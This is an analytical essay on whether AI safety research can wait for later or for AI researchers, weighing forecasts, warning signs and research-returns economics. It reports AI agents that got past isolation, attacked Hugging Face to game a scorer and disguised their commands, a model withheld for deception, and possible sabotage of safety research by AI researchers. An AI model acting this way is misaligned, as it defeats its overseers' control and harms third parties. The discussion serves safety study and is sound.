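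| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Routine work more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
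| Limited by labour more than by computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 | +1.24 |

Capabilities research ranks higher in the forecast mostly because its researchers can easily tell whether something worked. They can run a new training method and see whether the model gets a higher score. Carlsmith calls this "number-go-up" research and expects AI to learn it first, then ordinary experimental science, and finally conceptual research, where people can do little except think about whether an argument is right. Much of alignment theory is conceptual, and it had the lowest overall score, at 4.04, while agent scaffolding had the highest, at 7.35.

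The result depends heavily on the weights. Safety research needs less computing power, so extra labour should help it more, and this nearly cancels its disadvantage in feedback. If the weight on computing power were 5 instead of 2.5, the lead of 1.24 would shrink to 0.14. The two fields' scores also overlap. Testing models for dangerous capabilities, a safety area, scored 5.93, while improving initial training methods, a capabilities area, scored 5.37. The forecaster spent about a week on the project and asked readers to treat the conclusions lightly.

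A commenter gave a good reason to think that the forecast underrates safety research. Once AI can do tasks that take a week, developers have to test the next model on tasks at least that long to see whether it is better, so each test takes longer. A good, quicker substitute may be hard to find. Many safety experiments, however, still use tasks that take minutes or hours. The commenter admitted that longer tests do not slow every kind of capabilities research. Developers do not need to test whether a model has become more capable when they are only making it cheaper to run, and for initial training they already have a good, quick measure in how well the model predicts text.

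The commenter's point also shows why feedback in safety research is hard to improve. The most direct test of whether a powerful AI would take over is to give it the chance, which nobody can do safely, so researchers have to use shorter and safer substitutes. AI systems can run a great many of these, but somebody still has to judge whether good behaviour in them predicts good behaviour when the stakes are real.

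Another commenter suggested that some safety work benefits from quantity even when quality is mediocre. Researchers testing a monitoring method, for instance, might want thousands of examples of an AI hiding a flaw in a program, and these can be useful even if they would not fool an expert. In contrast, a mediocre idea for training a more capable model is worth almost nothing. The forecaster agreed that this mattered but did not add it to the scores.

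Theory may lag even though AI is very good at mathematics. David Demitri Africa, who writes about automated alignment research, reports the view that theoretical computer science will speed up less because it is hard to check whether someone has turned a messy problem into the right abstract one. In machine learning, researchers can partly make up for weak intuition by trying many things. If this is right, AI may soon prove any reasonable theorem about safe agents while people still disagree about which theorem would make an agent safe. Africa expects mathematicians and other theorists to become much more productive, which would raise the returns from funding the right ones.

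OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research, but it warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, and it says it does not yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A slowdown would help people who want to leave research to AI if it gave them more time to use systems that are capable enough to help but still under control.

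There is also an optimistic argument that AI labour will be abundant. Developers will need more and more research by AI to make AI much more capable, so a company about to build dangerous AI would already have an enormous amount of this labour and could use some of it for safety. Whether that is enough depends on how much work alignment needs compared with the next advance in capabilities, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

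### Results that look right

Even an AI that is trying to help can produce research that is persuasive and wrong. Carlsmith considers this problem before turning to AI systems that deliberately deceive people. He distinguishes two ways of evaluating research, which people usually combine. They can examine the output, for example by repeating an experiment or looking for a gap in a proof, or the process that produced it, for example by asking how often the same AI has been right before.

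How well review works depends on how many of the results are wrong to begin with. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 results and 300 are wrong. Reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones and reject 10% of the correct ones. They accept 630 correct results and 60 wrong ones, so about 9% of what they accept is wrong. If 700 of the original results were wrong, the same reviewers would accept 270 correct ones and 140 wrong ones, so about a third of what they accepted would be wrong.

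Errors also build up when one result depends on another. If each accepted result independently has a 9% chance of being wrong, and a safety method needs ten of them, there is only about a 40% chance that all ten are correct. AI systems of the same kind may also make the same mistakes, so a second AI reviewer may miss what the first one missed.

OpenAI's recent work in mathematics is a real example. On 6 October 2026 it released a large set of results from an internal model, many with formal versions of the proofs. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised 14 others that day and made further corrections later in the month.

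This was arguably a success, because somebody found the error within a day and withdrew everything that relied on it. But mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, and a computer can check a formal one completely, whereas alignment researchers often disagree about whether a result is progress. If MIRI and Christiano judged the same thousand AI-written papers, they would probably accept quite different ones.

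The best answer to this worry is to test an AI researcher on problems whose answers people already know, so that they don't have to judge every result from its text. For instance, one team could train a model to have a hidden flaw and then see whether the AI researcher's methods find it. An AI that solves hundreds of such problems deserves some trust on problems whose answers are unknown. The same tests would work on human researchers, who also publish persuasive mistakes, and people don't conclude from those mistakes that science is impossible.

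This answer is strong for methods that detect or remove a known kind of flaw, but much weaker for questions about AI far more capable than any that exists, because nobody can build the test cases yet. An AI that reasons well about planted flaws may still be wrong about flaws that arise naturally in a more capable system. It might also behave well in tests and then sabotage the research that matters, although one can expect AI researchers to be useful without being certain that none of them would do this. In the forecast, capabilities research still leads when sabotage is ignored completely, but its lead falls from 1.24 to 0.94.

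### What people would have to prepare

People who plan to leave research to AI therefore have a lot to do first. The January forecaster recommends that they:

- turn more safety problems into ones with a clear measure of success
- build research software now that can use each new model as soon as it appears
- write detailed research proposals, so that AI systems have to supply fewer of the ideas
- publish failed experiments and internal notes, which AI systems could learn from

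Most of this is direct research or close to it, and people have to do it before AI systems can help. Some of it would also help capabilities researchers, who could use the same software.

AI companies could also let safety researchers use a new model first. If the model made research ten times as fast, a month of exclusive use would give them ten months of progress at today's pace. But each company would lose a month to its competitors. Limits on one model also do not automatically move resources to safety. When OpenAI put extra security restrictions on Astra in August, the computing power used for experiments with models of that class fell by 59% in a week. According to OpenAI, experiments with its other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

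People must also be able to judge the results, and they mostly learn to do that by doing research themselves. If a field stops training junior researchers because AI can do their work, it may run short of qualified reviewers just as AI systems start producing more research than ever. A funder who expects AI to do nearly all the safety research in 2030 still has a reason to pay for research by students in 2026, even if AI could soon produce the same results more cheaply.

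## Whether warning signs come early enough and bring resources

Anyone who postpones safety research needs some event or measurement to signal when to start. Hanson expects AI to improve gradually enough to give plenty of warning. But waiting works only if a warning sign appears, the people who control money and staff accept that it is serious, and they then move money and staff into safety research.

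A warning sign may not appear in time. AI could improve suddenly, a dangerous system could hide what it is doing, or a company could keep an internal accident secret. If a sign does appear, people can dismiss it as a software bug or a one-off, especially when taking it seriously would cost them money. Even people who accept it may pay only to stop the same accident from happening again, or find nobody qualified to hire.

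Suppose there is a 70% chance that a sign appears early enough, a 70% chance that funders then accept it, and a 70% chance that they then respond well. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The delays also add up. If funders take two years to accept a sign and the lead time is eight years, as in the start-by example, the sign has to appear ten years before the dangerous AI does.

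### Yudkowsky's argument that there will be no alarm

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that general acceptance will never come in time. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. A student sitting alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but one sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. The usual explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened, so everyone tries to look calm while checking how the others react.

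Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm helps mainly by making it socially safe to leave, because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it. He predicted that nothing short of a working human-level AI would make it socially safe to worry about AI in the same way. He expected earlier signs, but thought people could always argue about what they meant.

One of his reasons was that even the people closest to a breakthrough often don't see it coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. People who knew less than Wright or Fermi would have been even more surprised.

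Yudkowsky also doubted that experts who called human-level AI distant based their forecasts on a model of progress. He once asked a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One suggested that AI would not score 80% or 90% on a particular test of language understanding. A few months later, AI scores on that test improved unexpectedly by a large amount, but stayed below 80%.

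He was just as sceptical that people who plan to act later will do so. In the early years of what is now MIRI, people who said they would donate next year were often still saying so a year later. He advised anyone postponing alignment work to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best plan they could with current technology, and to publish it, so that they would at least notice how weak it was.

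The forecasting examples show that experts can miss a breakthrough two or three years away, but not how often they do. Yudkowsky picked famous cases in which experts thought a breakthrough was further away than it was. Hanson's list of automation scares includes cases in which people expected change too soon, and a funder who responded to every alarming demonstration since the 1930s would have started too early several times.

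### Grace's reply

Grace (2021), writing for AI Impacts, agreed that fear of embarrassment probably makes people too slow to react to danger. But she doubted that people wait for alarms, or that alarms work as Yudkowsky described. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person sitting with actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, and left readily when a person in a vest told them to go. She thinks alarms mostly work by alerting people who have not noticed the fire, giving people an excuse to check, or making it clear that someone in authority wants them out.

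In her account, concern usually grows step by step. When there may be a fire, someone asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another person thinks so too, and somebody goes to look. Embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. Concern about the ozone layer began with a few scientists. A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences supported them, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, also began with a few people and led to a conference on the risks, though other scientists opposed them throughout. She knew of no single event in either case that had persuaded everyone at once.

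These cases show that people can act on a risk without an alarm. But Grace was looking for cases in which caution had been abundant, so they aren't evidence that people usually act in time. A commenter also objected that if alarms rarely arise by themselves, there may be more reason to worry, because nobody has set up a way to reach agreement.

Grace's essay contains a partial answer, which is that people install fire alarms and write evacuation rules long before a fire, when nobody looks frightened for doing so. A funder could likewise commit now to releasing a set sum when an AI first passes a specified test. That would greatly improve a plan to postpone research, because nobody would have to argue about the sign after it appeared. But it would cover only the signs people had anticipated.

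Events since 2017 fit parts of both accounts. According to the explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, people had at various times proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that human-level AI was close. AI has now passed all of these without producing general agreement on this, as Yudkowsky predicted. But Metaculus forecasts of the time until human-level AI still became far shorter without any single event that everybody accepted as a sign, which is closer to Grace's picture.

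### Faster progress gives fewer signs

The number of warnings depends on the length of the warning period, which is the time between when AI becomes capable of visible but limited harm and when it becomes capable of catastrophe. The table assumes that serious incidents happen at random times during this period, once every two years on average.

| Warning period | Incidents to expect | Chance of no incident | Chance that the first comes at least eight years before the end |
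|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 10 | under 0.01% | 99.8% |
| 10 years | 5 | 0.7% | 63% |
| 5 years | 2.5 | 8% | 0% |
| 1 year | 0.5 | 61% | 0% |

With a five-year warning period, people will very probably see at least one incident, but even an incident at the start would leave too little time to complete an eight-year programme. If progress ran at 1.9 times its historical rate, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a ten-year warning period would shrink to just over five years.

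Incidents may also become more frequent as people use AI for more things. If they were ten times as frequent, a five-year period would bring about 25 of them, and funders would find it much harder to dismiss them all. But the warning period would still be less than five years, even counting from the first incident.

### Problems that decision-makers cannot see

Some problems may never produce a clear warning sign. In 2025 Wei Dai distinguished "legible" problems, which company leaders and policymakers can easily understand, from "illegible" ones, which are obscure, hard to grasp or in a common blind spot. An AI that breaks into another company's servers is a legible problem. An illegible one might be an AI that gives persuasive but subtly bad advice on moral questions, where nobody knows how to check the answers.

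Wei Dai argued that leaders are unlikely to release an AI while they can see an unsolved problem, but may well release one whose remaining problems are hidden from them. Solving the visible problems can therefore bring the release forward and leave less time to solve the hidden ones. For example, if researchers will solve the visible problems by 2030 and the hidden ones by 2034, and companies release the AI as soon as the visible ones are solved, the release comes four years before the hidden problems are solved. If extra researchers solve the visible problems by 2028, the release comes two years sooner and the gap grows to six years. Dai concluded that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

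Hidden problems are a serious difficulty for postponement. A funder who waits until a problem looks important will never pay for research on one that stays hidden, and she may even take the lack of visible trouble as a reason to keep saving. Ord's advice to build up flexible resources does not solve this by itself, because somebody still has to notice the problem before directing resources to it.

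Several commenters doubted that leaders would hold back an AI even for problems they could see. One pointed out that the Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". If companies release their models regardless, solving visible problems makes the models safer without bringing the release forward. Wei Dai also suggested that Christiano might reply that researchers sometimes have to solve a visible problem first to gain the skills for a hidden one. Other readers asked for examples, and Wei Dai later published a list of problems he had tried to make more visible. Some of these hidden problems had become easier to see over the years.

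### Leo Szilard and the atomic bomb

Past warnings could help settle how quickly people accept a sign. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* describes a search for efforts that resembled work on AI safety in six ways:

- The danger was unlike earlier problems.
- Highly credible scientists were not very concerned about it.
- Predicting it took a fairly complicated argument.
- The response was useful for little else.
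- People had one attempt, with little feedback on whether it was working.
- They began at least 15 years before they expected the danger.

Some people have suggested that very few successful efforts have these features. This would be a reason for pessimism about AI safety only if efforts with these features usually fail. If hardly anyone has tried, we can learn little from the small number of successes.

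The best match was the physicist Leo Szilard. In 1934, before anyone had discovered nuclear fission, he patented the nuclear chain reaction and described its potential for explosives. He wanted the British government to keep the patent secret. The War Office turned him down, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in 1936. Most other scientists showed little interest in the danger for at least five years, partly because the physics seemed speculative. The first atomic bombs came in 1945, 11 years after the patent. It is unclear how far off Szilard thought they were, but AI Impacts considers 15 years or more quite plausible.

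The other examples were also about nuclear weapons, and most were weaker. Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, only six years before the bomb. H. G. Wells described atomic weapons in a 1914 novel, but it is not clear that he wrote it to reduce the danger.

Szilard's case shows that someone can identify a new danger a decade ahead and find something to do about it. He was worrying about atomic bombs in 1935, which Hanson's argument seemed to make absurd. His case also shows that gaining acceptance can take up much of the available time. He met with indifference for five of the 11 years, which left six, less than the eight-year lead time in the start-by example. The discovery of fission in late 1938 gave physicists a much clearer sign, and by 1940 Szilard and his colleagues had persuaded many scientists and journal editors to keep research secret. But anyone who had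 waited for that discovery would have had less than seven years.

A single case cannot show how often people ignore such warnings. Even if they ignored only one in five, a case picked at random could well be an ignored one. Szilard is also not a random case, since people remember him partly because the bomb was built. Someone who warned just as carefully about a danger that never arrived would be much harder to find. AI Impacts also assessed only how well the cases fit its criteria, and left open whether the efforts had worked.

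### What changed after the July 2026 attack

A more recent test came in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on a message board during an evaluation of their hacking skills, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat on tasks that were often impossible.

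The table lists some of what followed, counting from 11 July, when the attack on Hugging Face began.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July | Outside investigators arrive at OpenAI | 18 |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows the development of Astra, a model it has not yet released | 27 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause and wider monitoring | 38 |
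| 20 September | A second pause begins | 71 |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes draft guidelines for training, and news emerges that it has shelved another model | 79 |
| 18 November | OpenAI sets out its safeguards from training to release | 130 |

#### Pauses and rules

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. Staff who receive a top-priority alert now have 30 minutes to establish that it is false; otherwise, they should pause the activity.

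The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and lasted until 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had already called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

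Most of these measures limit what a misbehaving model can reach, but OpenAI also began training its most capable models to be more honest and less inclined to exploit weaknesses in their tests. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Decision-makers can easily see that an agent has escaped, but it is harder to find and fix the reasons it tried.

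#### Release decisions

OpenAI slowed Astra for a separate reason. It said the model had played no part in the attack, but that tests could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability, a threshold in the company's own safety rules. Those rules required suitable safeguards before development could continue at full speed. This was the kind of alarm Grace suggested building, and OpenAI acted on it without needing outsiders to agree about the danger.

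The delay was short. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and announced stronger safeguards for the release. Ten days later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) already referred to the model's launch.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its rules because most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the concerns were still theoretical. Hanson could fairly take this as evidence that people plan better once they can study actual systems. But the old rules slowed Astra, and without them OpenAI would have had to invent a threshold during a crisis.

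Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. This gives some support to Wei Dai's assumption that leaders will hold back an AI when they can see a problem with it, though the evidence covers only one company and a few weeks.

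#### Research capacity

There is much less evidence that the attack led to more safety research. In its August statement, OpenAI said it was continuing to "invest aggressively" in alignment research, but gave no figures for staff or budget. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources towards safety. Siddiqui mentions employee resignations as well as warnings from former researchers, so a warning sign can also lead staff to leave.

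The clearest figure is OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors, or about $2 million for every $10 million. That money pays for catching bad behaviour, not for finding out how to prevent it. OpenAI said it would move safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first, but most of the computing power freed by the restrictions on Astra went to experiments with other models. Outside the company, Coefficient Giving had already doubled its spending in 2025, before the attack, so that increase cannot be a response to it.

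The outside investigation shows why money alone may not help much after an incident. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They used about $400,000 worth of free AI credits, so money for computing was probably not the main constraint. METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. It would also require access and people who already know what to look for.

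Pauses can partly make up for a shortage of researchers by giving them more time. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. For a group of 100 safety researchers, that adds about seven researcher-years before the next model, if they can keep working and nobody else builds it first. Neither condition fully held. Some safety experiments also had to wait for secure systems, and Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, but Siddiqui thought agreement might be hard to reach.

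Five months is also too short to judge whether more research capacity is coming. If building a field takes three years, about a seventh of that time has passed, and new recruits would barely have started. The missing figures are therefore weak evidence that the response will stop at pauses and rules.

The time remaining may also be short. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in August that frontier agents would probably be able, within six months, to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. She was not sure there would be another warning as clear, because later agents could hide their activity better. The agents in the July attack had already disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

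A funder who waited for something like the July attack and then immediately started an eight-year programme would finish in mid-2034. That is four years before Ord's median date for transformative AI, but about seven years after the date when Lifland and his colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher.

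## How fast returns fall as researchers are added

A late start is less dangerous if a large field can do in a few years what a small one would have done in decades. Hanson guessed that 10,000 researchers can do about as much in a year as 100 can in a century. Whether that is right depends largely on the returns exponent, λ (lambda).

Economists use it in a standard equation for how people produce ideas:

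growth of knowledge = δ × L^λ × A^φ

The left side is the amount of new knowledge produced in a year. L is the number of researchers that year, A is the stock of knowledge they start with, and δ (delta) is a constant that sets the pace. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If λ is 0.5, they produce only 1.4 times as much, for instance because some duplicate each other's work. The last exponent, φ (phi), describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. If φ is above zero, earlier discoveries make new ones come faster. If it is below zero, new discoveries come more slowly because researchers have already made the easy ones.

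### A steady programme and a late surge

Compare 100 researchers working for 20 years with 1,000 working for two. Both programmes use 2,000 researcher-years. Leaving A aside for now, and with λ at 0.5, their outputs are

steady programme: 20 × 100^0.5 = 200

late surge: 2 × 1,000^0.5 = 63

so the surge achieves 32% as much. The table gives the result for other values of λ. It also shows two ways for the surge to catch up, which are to hire more people for the same two years or to make each of the 1,000 more productive.

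| λ | Output of the surge, as a share of the steady programme's | Researchers needed to catch up | Or: productivity needed, compared with early work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1,000 | the same |
| 0.75 | 56% | about 2,200 | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 32% | 10,000 | 3.2 times |
| 0.4 | 25% | about 32,000 | 4 times |
| 0.2 | 16% | 10 million | 6.3 times |

As λ falls, the surge soon cannot catch up by hiring more researchers. At λ = 0.5, it needs ten times as many researcher-years as the steady programme to match its output, and the saved money will not cover that. If savings doubled the surge to 2,000 researchers, its output would rise from 32% to 45% of the steady programme's. At λ = 0.75, the same doubling would bring it to 95%.

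Higher productivity is a stronger argument for waiting. Better knowledge and tools could well make late researchers 3.2 times as productive, which would make up for the whole loss at λ = 0.5. Ord's factor of ten would make the surge the better choice even at λ = 0.2.

But the steady programme's researchers also have the better tools in their last two years. If the tools help them as much as they help the newcomers, late work has to be 4.2 times as productive as early work, not 3.2 times, for the surge to match the steady programme. The steady programme's researchers also have up to 18 years more experience than the newcomers by then.

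Hanson's own comparison is more demanding because it fits a century of work into a year. At λ = 0.75, his 10,000 researchers working for one year would do 32% as much as 100 working for a century, and at λ = 0.5 they would do only 10% as much. With λ at 0.5, the later group would match the earlier one only if having real systems to study made it ten times as productive.

### Returns that fall over time

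λ measures the loss from working in parallel, such as when 1,000 people join a field of ten researchers next year and get in each other's way. People often confuse this with the loss measured by φ, which comes from solving the easiest problems first. If the ten researchers stay in the field for 40 years, they will slow down for this second reason even if nobody joins them.

The best-known evidence is mostly about the first kind. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They define research productivity as the growth rate of some measure, such as chip density or crop yield, divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculate that number by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, so a less able recruit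 who earns less counts for less.

A 2017 draft by Bloom and colleagues gives these figures:

| Field | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | Years for it to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 13 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 10 |
| Corn yields, two measures | 1969–2009 | 6.2–9.9% | 7–11 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 3.5% | 20 |
| Cancer survival, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | 5.7% | 12 |
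| Sales of listed companies | three decades | 11.1% | 6 |

Productivity fell in almost every case, although by one measure it rose slightly for cotton. Cancer research is a partial exception, because its productivity rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it began to fall. In 1985 each published trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one. Research in a young field, such as AI safety, can apparently get easier before it gets harder.

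If λ is 1, each doubling of chip density increased the number of researchers needed for the next doubling by only about 15%. Research productivity in chips fell so far because density doubled more than 20 times. In the economy as a whole, doubling productivity would require about ten times as many researchers to maintain the same growth rate. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, an essay on this research, points out that harder ideas do not by themselves stop growth. In these data, growth continued because the number of researchers kept rising.

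Losses from parallel work could explain part of the fall. If λ were 0.75, 18 times as many researchers would count as 8.7 times as much effort, and if λ were 0.5, as 4.2 times. But some decline would remain unless λ were zero, in which case extra researchers would add nothing. We can therefore infer little about λ from the 18-fold increase.

The difference matters for the timing of safety research because φ affects both programmes. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) solve a version of the standard equation in *Estimating Idea Production*. Their solution implies that the knowledge a programme reaches depends on its starting point and on the sum of L^λ over the years, as long as φ is below 1. At λ = 0.5, the surge therefore needs 10,000 researchers to catch up, no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find.

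φ does affect how far behind the surge ends up if it fails to catch up. Suppose both programmes start from almost nothing and λ is 0.5. The surge ends with 32% as much knowledge as the steady programme if φ is zero, but 56% if φ is −1, because the steady programme's extra effort went into the hardest discoveries.

### Disputes over the productivity figures

One objection is to how Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity. They expect a constant number of researchers to produce constant percentage growth, and the OECD considers the choice of measure central to the debate. Suppose a constant number of plant breeders add one bushel an acre to corn yields every year. When yields rise from 50 bushels to 100, growth falls from 2% to 1%, so research productivity has halved by this measure, even though the breeders still add one bushel an acre each year.

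Another objection is that one cannot simply compare this year's researchers with this year's growth, because research adds to a stock of knowledge that can raise productivity for many years and may eventually become obsolete. Alston and Pardey (2022) argue this from the history of agriculture in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*. They doubt that productivity growth has slowed because researchers have become less productive.

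A further challenge comes from patent data. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, the economist Teresa Fort and colleagues found that the average US firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50% since 1977. The figures vary too much to establish a rise, but they show nothing like the fall that Bloom and colleagues' results would predict. Breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, had tripled per research dollar. The essay blames markets that no longer reward the most innovative firms.

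Patents are an imperfect measure too, because, as Erdil and colleagues note, changes in patent law can alter how many people file without any change in the research. The estimated fall in productivity also depends heavily on which companies' spending is included. For chips, it ranges from eightfold to 26-fold, and for Intel alone it is 347-fold.

If Fort and colleagues are right, the hard part is putting ideas to use. That would do little to support a late start in AI safety, because developers and governments still have to adopt the results after the researchers finish.

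### Estimates of λ

Measuring λ requires separating the effect of more researchers from that of more accumulated knowledge, which is very hard when both grow steadily together. In the US data that Bloom and colleagues used, the number of researchers and the level of productivity have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, as a result, the 67 years of data provide only about as much information on λ as three independent years would.

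| What the study covers | Estimate of λ | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1948–2014 (Erdil and colleagues) | 1.33 | standard error of 0.82 |
| Stockfish, a chess program (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.39 | standard error of 0.08 |
| Computer vision (Erdil and colleagues) | 1.41 | 90% range of 0.29 to 6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning (Erdil and colleagues) | 1.48 | 90% range of 0.27 to 6.7 |

The estimate for the US economy is compatible with both zero and two, so it can't help in choosing between a steady programme and a surge. The estimates in the last two rows are not much more useful. Each rests on a single figure for how fast the software improved, so it depends heavily on the authors' starting assumptions.

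The Stockfish estimate is by far the most precise, but it counts computer tests rather than researchers. Volunteers test proposed changes to the program over thousands of games, and Erdil and colleagues counted the tests completed each day. An exponent of 0.39 means that ten times as many tests produced about 2.5 times as much progress. Ten times as many programmers with new ideas might have produced more or less than that. People may also run more tests when the program is improving quickly, which would bias the estimate.

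*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined many published estimates of λ and found an average of around 0.2. It also found some evidence of publication bias, and the estimates tended to be higher when the original study measured labour. The average covers countries and industries that have little in common with a small research field. It is also hard to believe that λ is 0.2 in such a field, because 1,000 researchers would then produce only about four times as much in a year as one researcher.

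Many writers assume a value. Bloom and colleagues use 1 in their main results and 0.75 as a check. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which estimates how far AI could speed up technology, also uses 0.75. Cook and Corlouer's default of 0.3 applied to spending, which can go to computers and higher salaries as well as more researchers. Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule instead concerns the total work done by a deadline, and treats a researcher-year as equally useful whenever it happens.

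There may be no single right value of λ. Bloom and colleagues expect it to be lower in the short run, since doubling a field within a year causes more duplication and uses up more of the available talent than doubling it gradually. A surge is a short-run increase, so it would gain less from each added researcher. They also mention that the economist Michael Kremer considered values above 1, because researchers can learn from each other. This could happen in a field of five people, where a sixth may be the first person able to check the others' work.

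*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how λ could fall as a field grows. Researchers would divide up the most easily shared tasks first, leaving later arrivals mostly with tasks that are hard to share. A λ estimated from a field that grew from 100 people to 200 would then be too high for growth from 1,000 to 10,000.

Any value between about 0.3 and 0.8 seems defensible for a research field over a few years. Within that range, the two-year surge achieves 20% to 63% as much as the steady programme, not counting any gain from better tools.

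### What happens in large fields and large teams

Newcomers have to learn a field's existing results before they can add to them. Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Benjamin Jones (2009), who found that inventors were getting their first patent at a later age and working in larger teams. He argued that people have to learn more and more before they can advance knowledge. There is less to learn in AI safety than in physics, so newcomers should be able to contribute sooner. The wait before they can contribute will lengthen as the field matures, so the later a surge of untrained people begins, the longer it will take to produce research.

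A field's size can also affect which ideas get attention. Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field published more papers, citations went increasingly to papers that were already well known, and new papers had less chance of becoming central, possibly because readers who cannot keep up rely on work they already recognise. If a field grew tenfold in a year, most of its new researchers might therefore work on the ideas it happened to have at the start.

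Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) found a related pattern in more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Small teams tended to introduce new directions, while large teams tended to develop existing ones. Most of the difference remained when the same person moved between small and large teams, so it does not simply reflect who joins them.

Both studies rely on citations, which are an imperfect guide to progress. A large field may keep citing the same papers because they are right. Still, the results suggest that a surge would work better if researchers already knew which directions were promising, and that a funder who does not know should pay for many small teams.

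### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who had managed a huge software project at IBM, observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

Returns fall partly because experienced people have to train newcomers. Suppose ten people have three months left to finish a program, and their manager hires ten more. The newcomers need three months to become useful, and each takes up a quarter of an experienced colleague's time. The team loses 7.5 of its 30 person-months and gains nothing before the deadline.

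The other reason is communication. If everyone in a group of n people has to keep in touch with everyone else, the number of links is

n(n − 1) / 2

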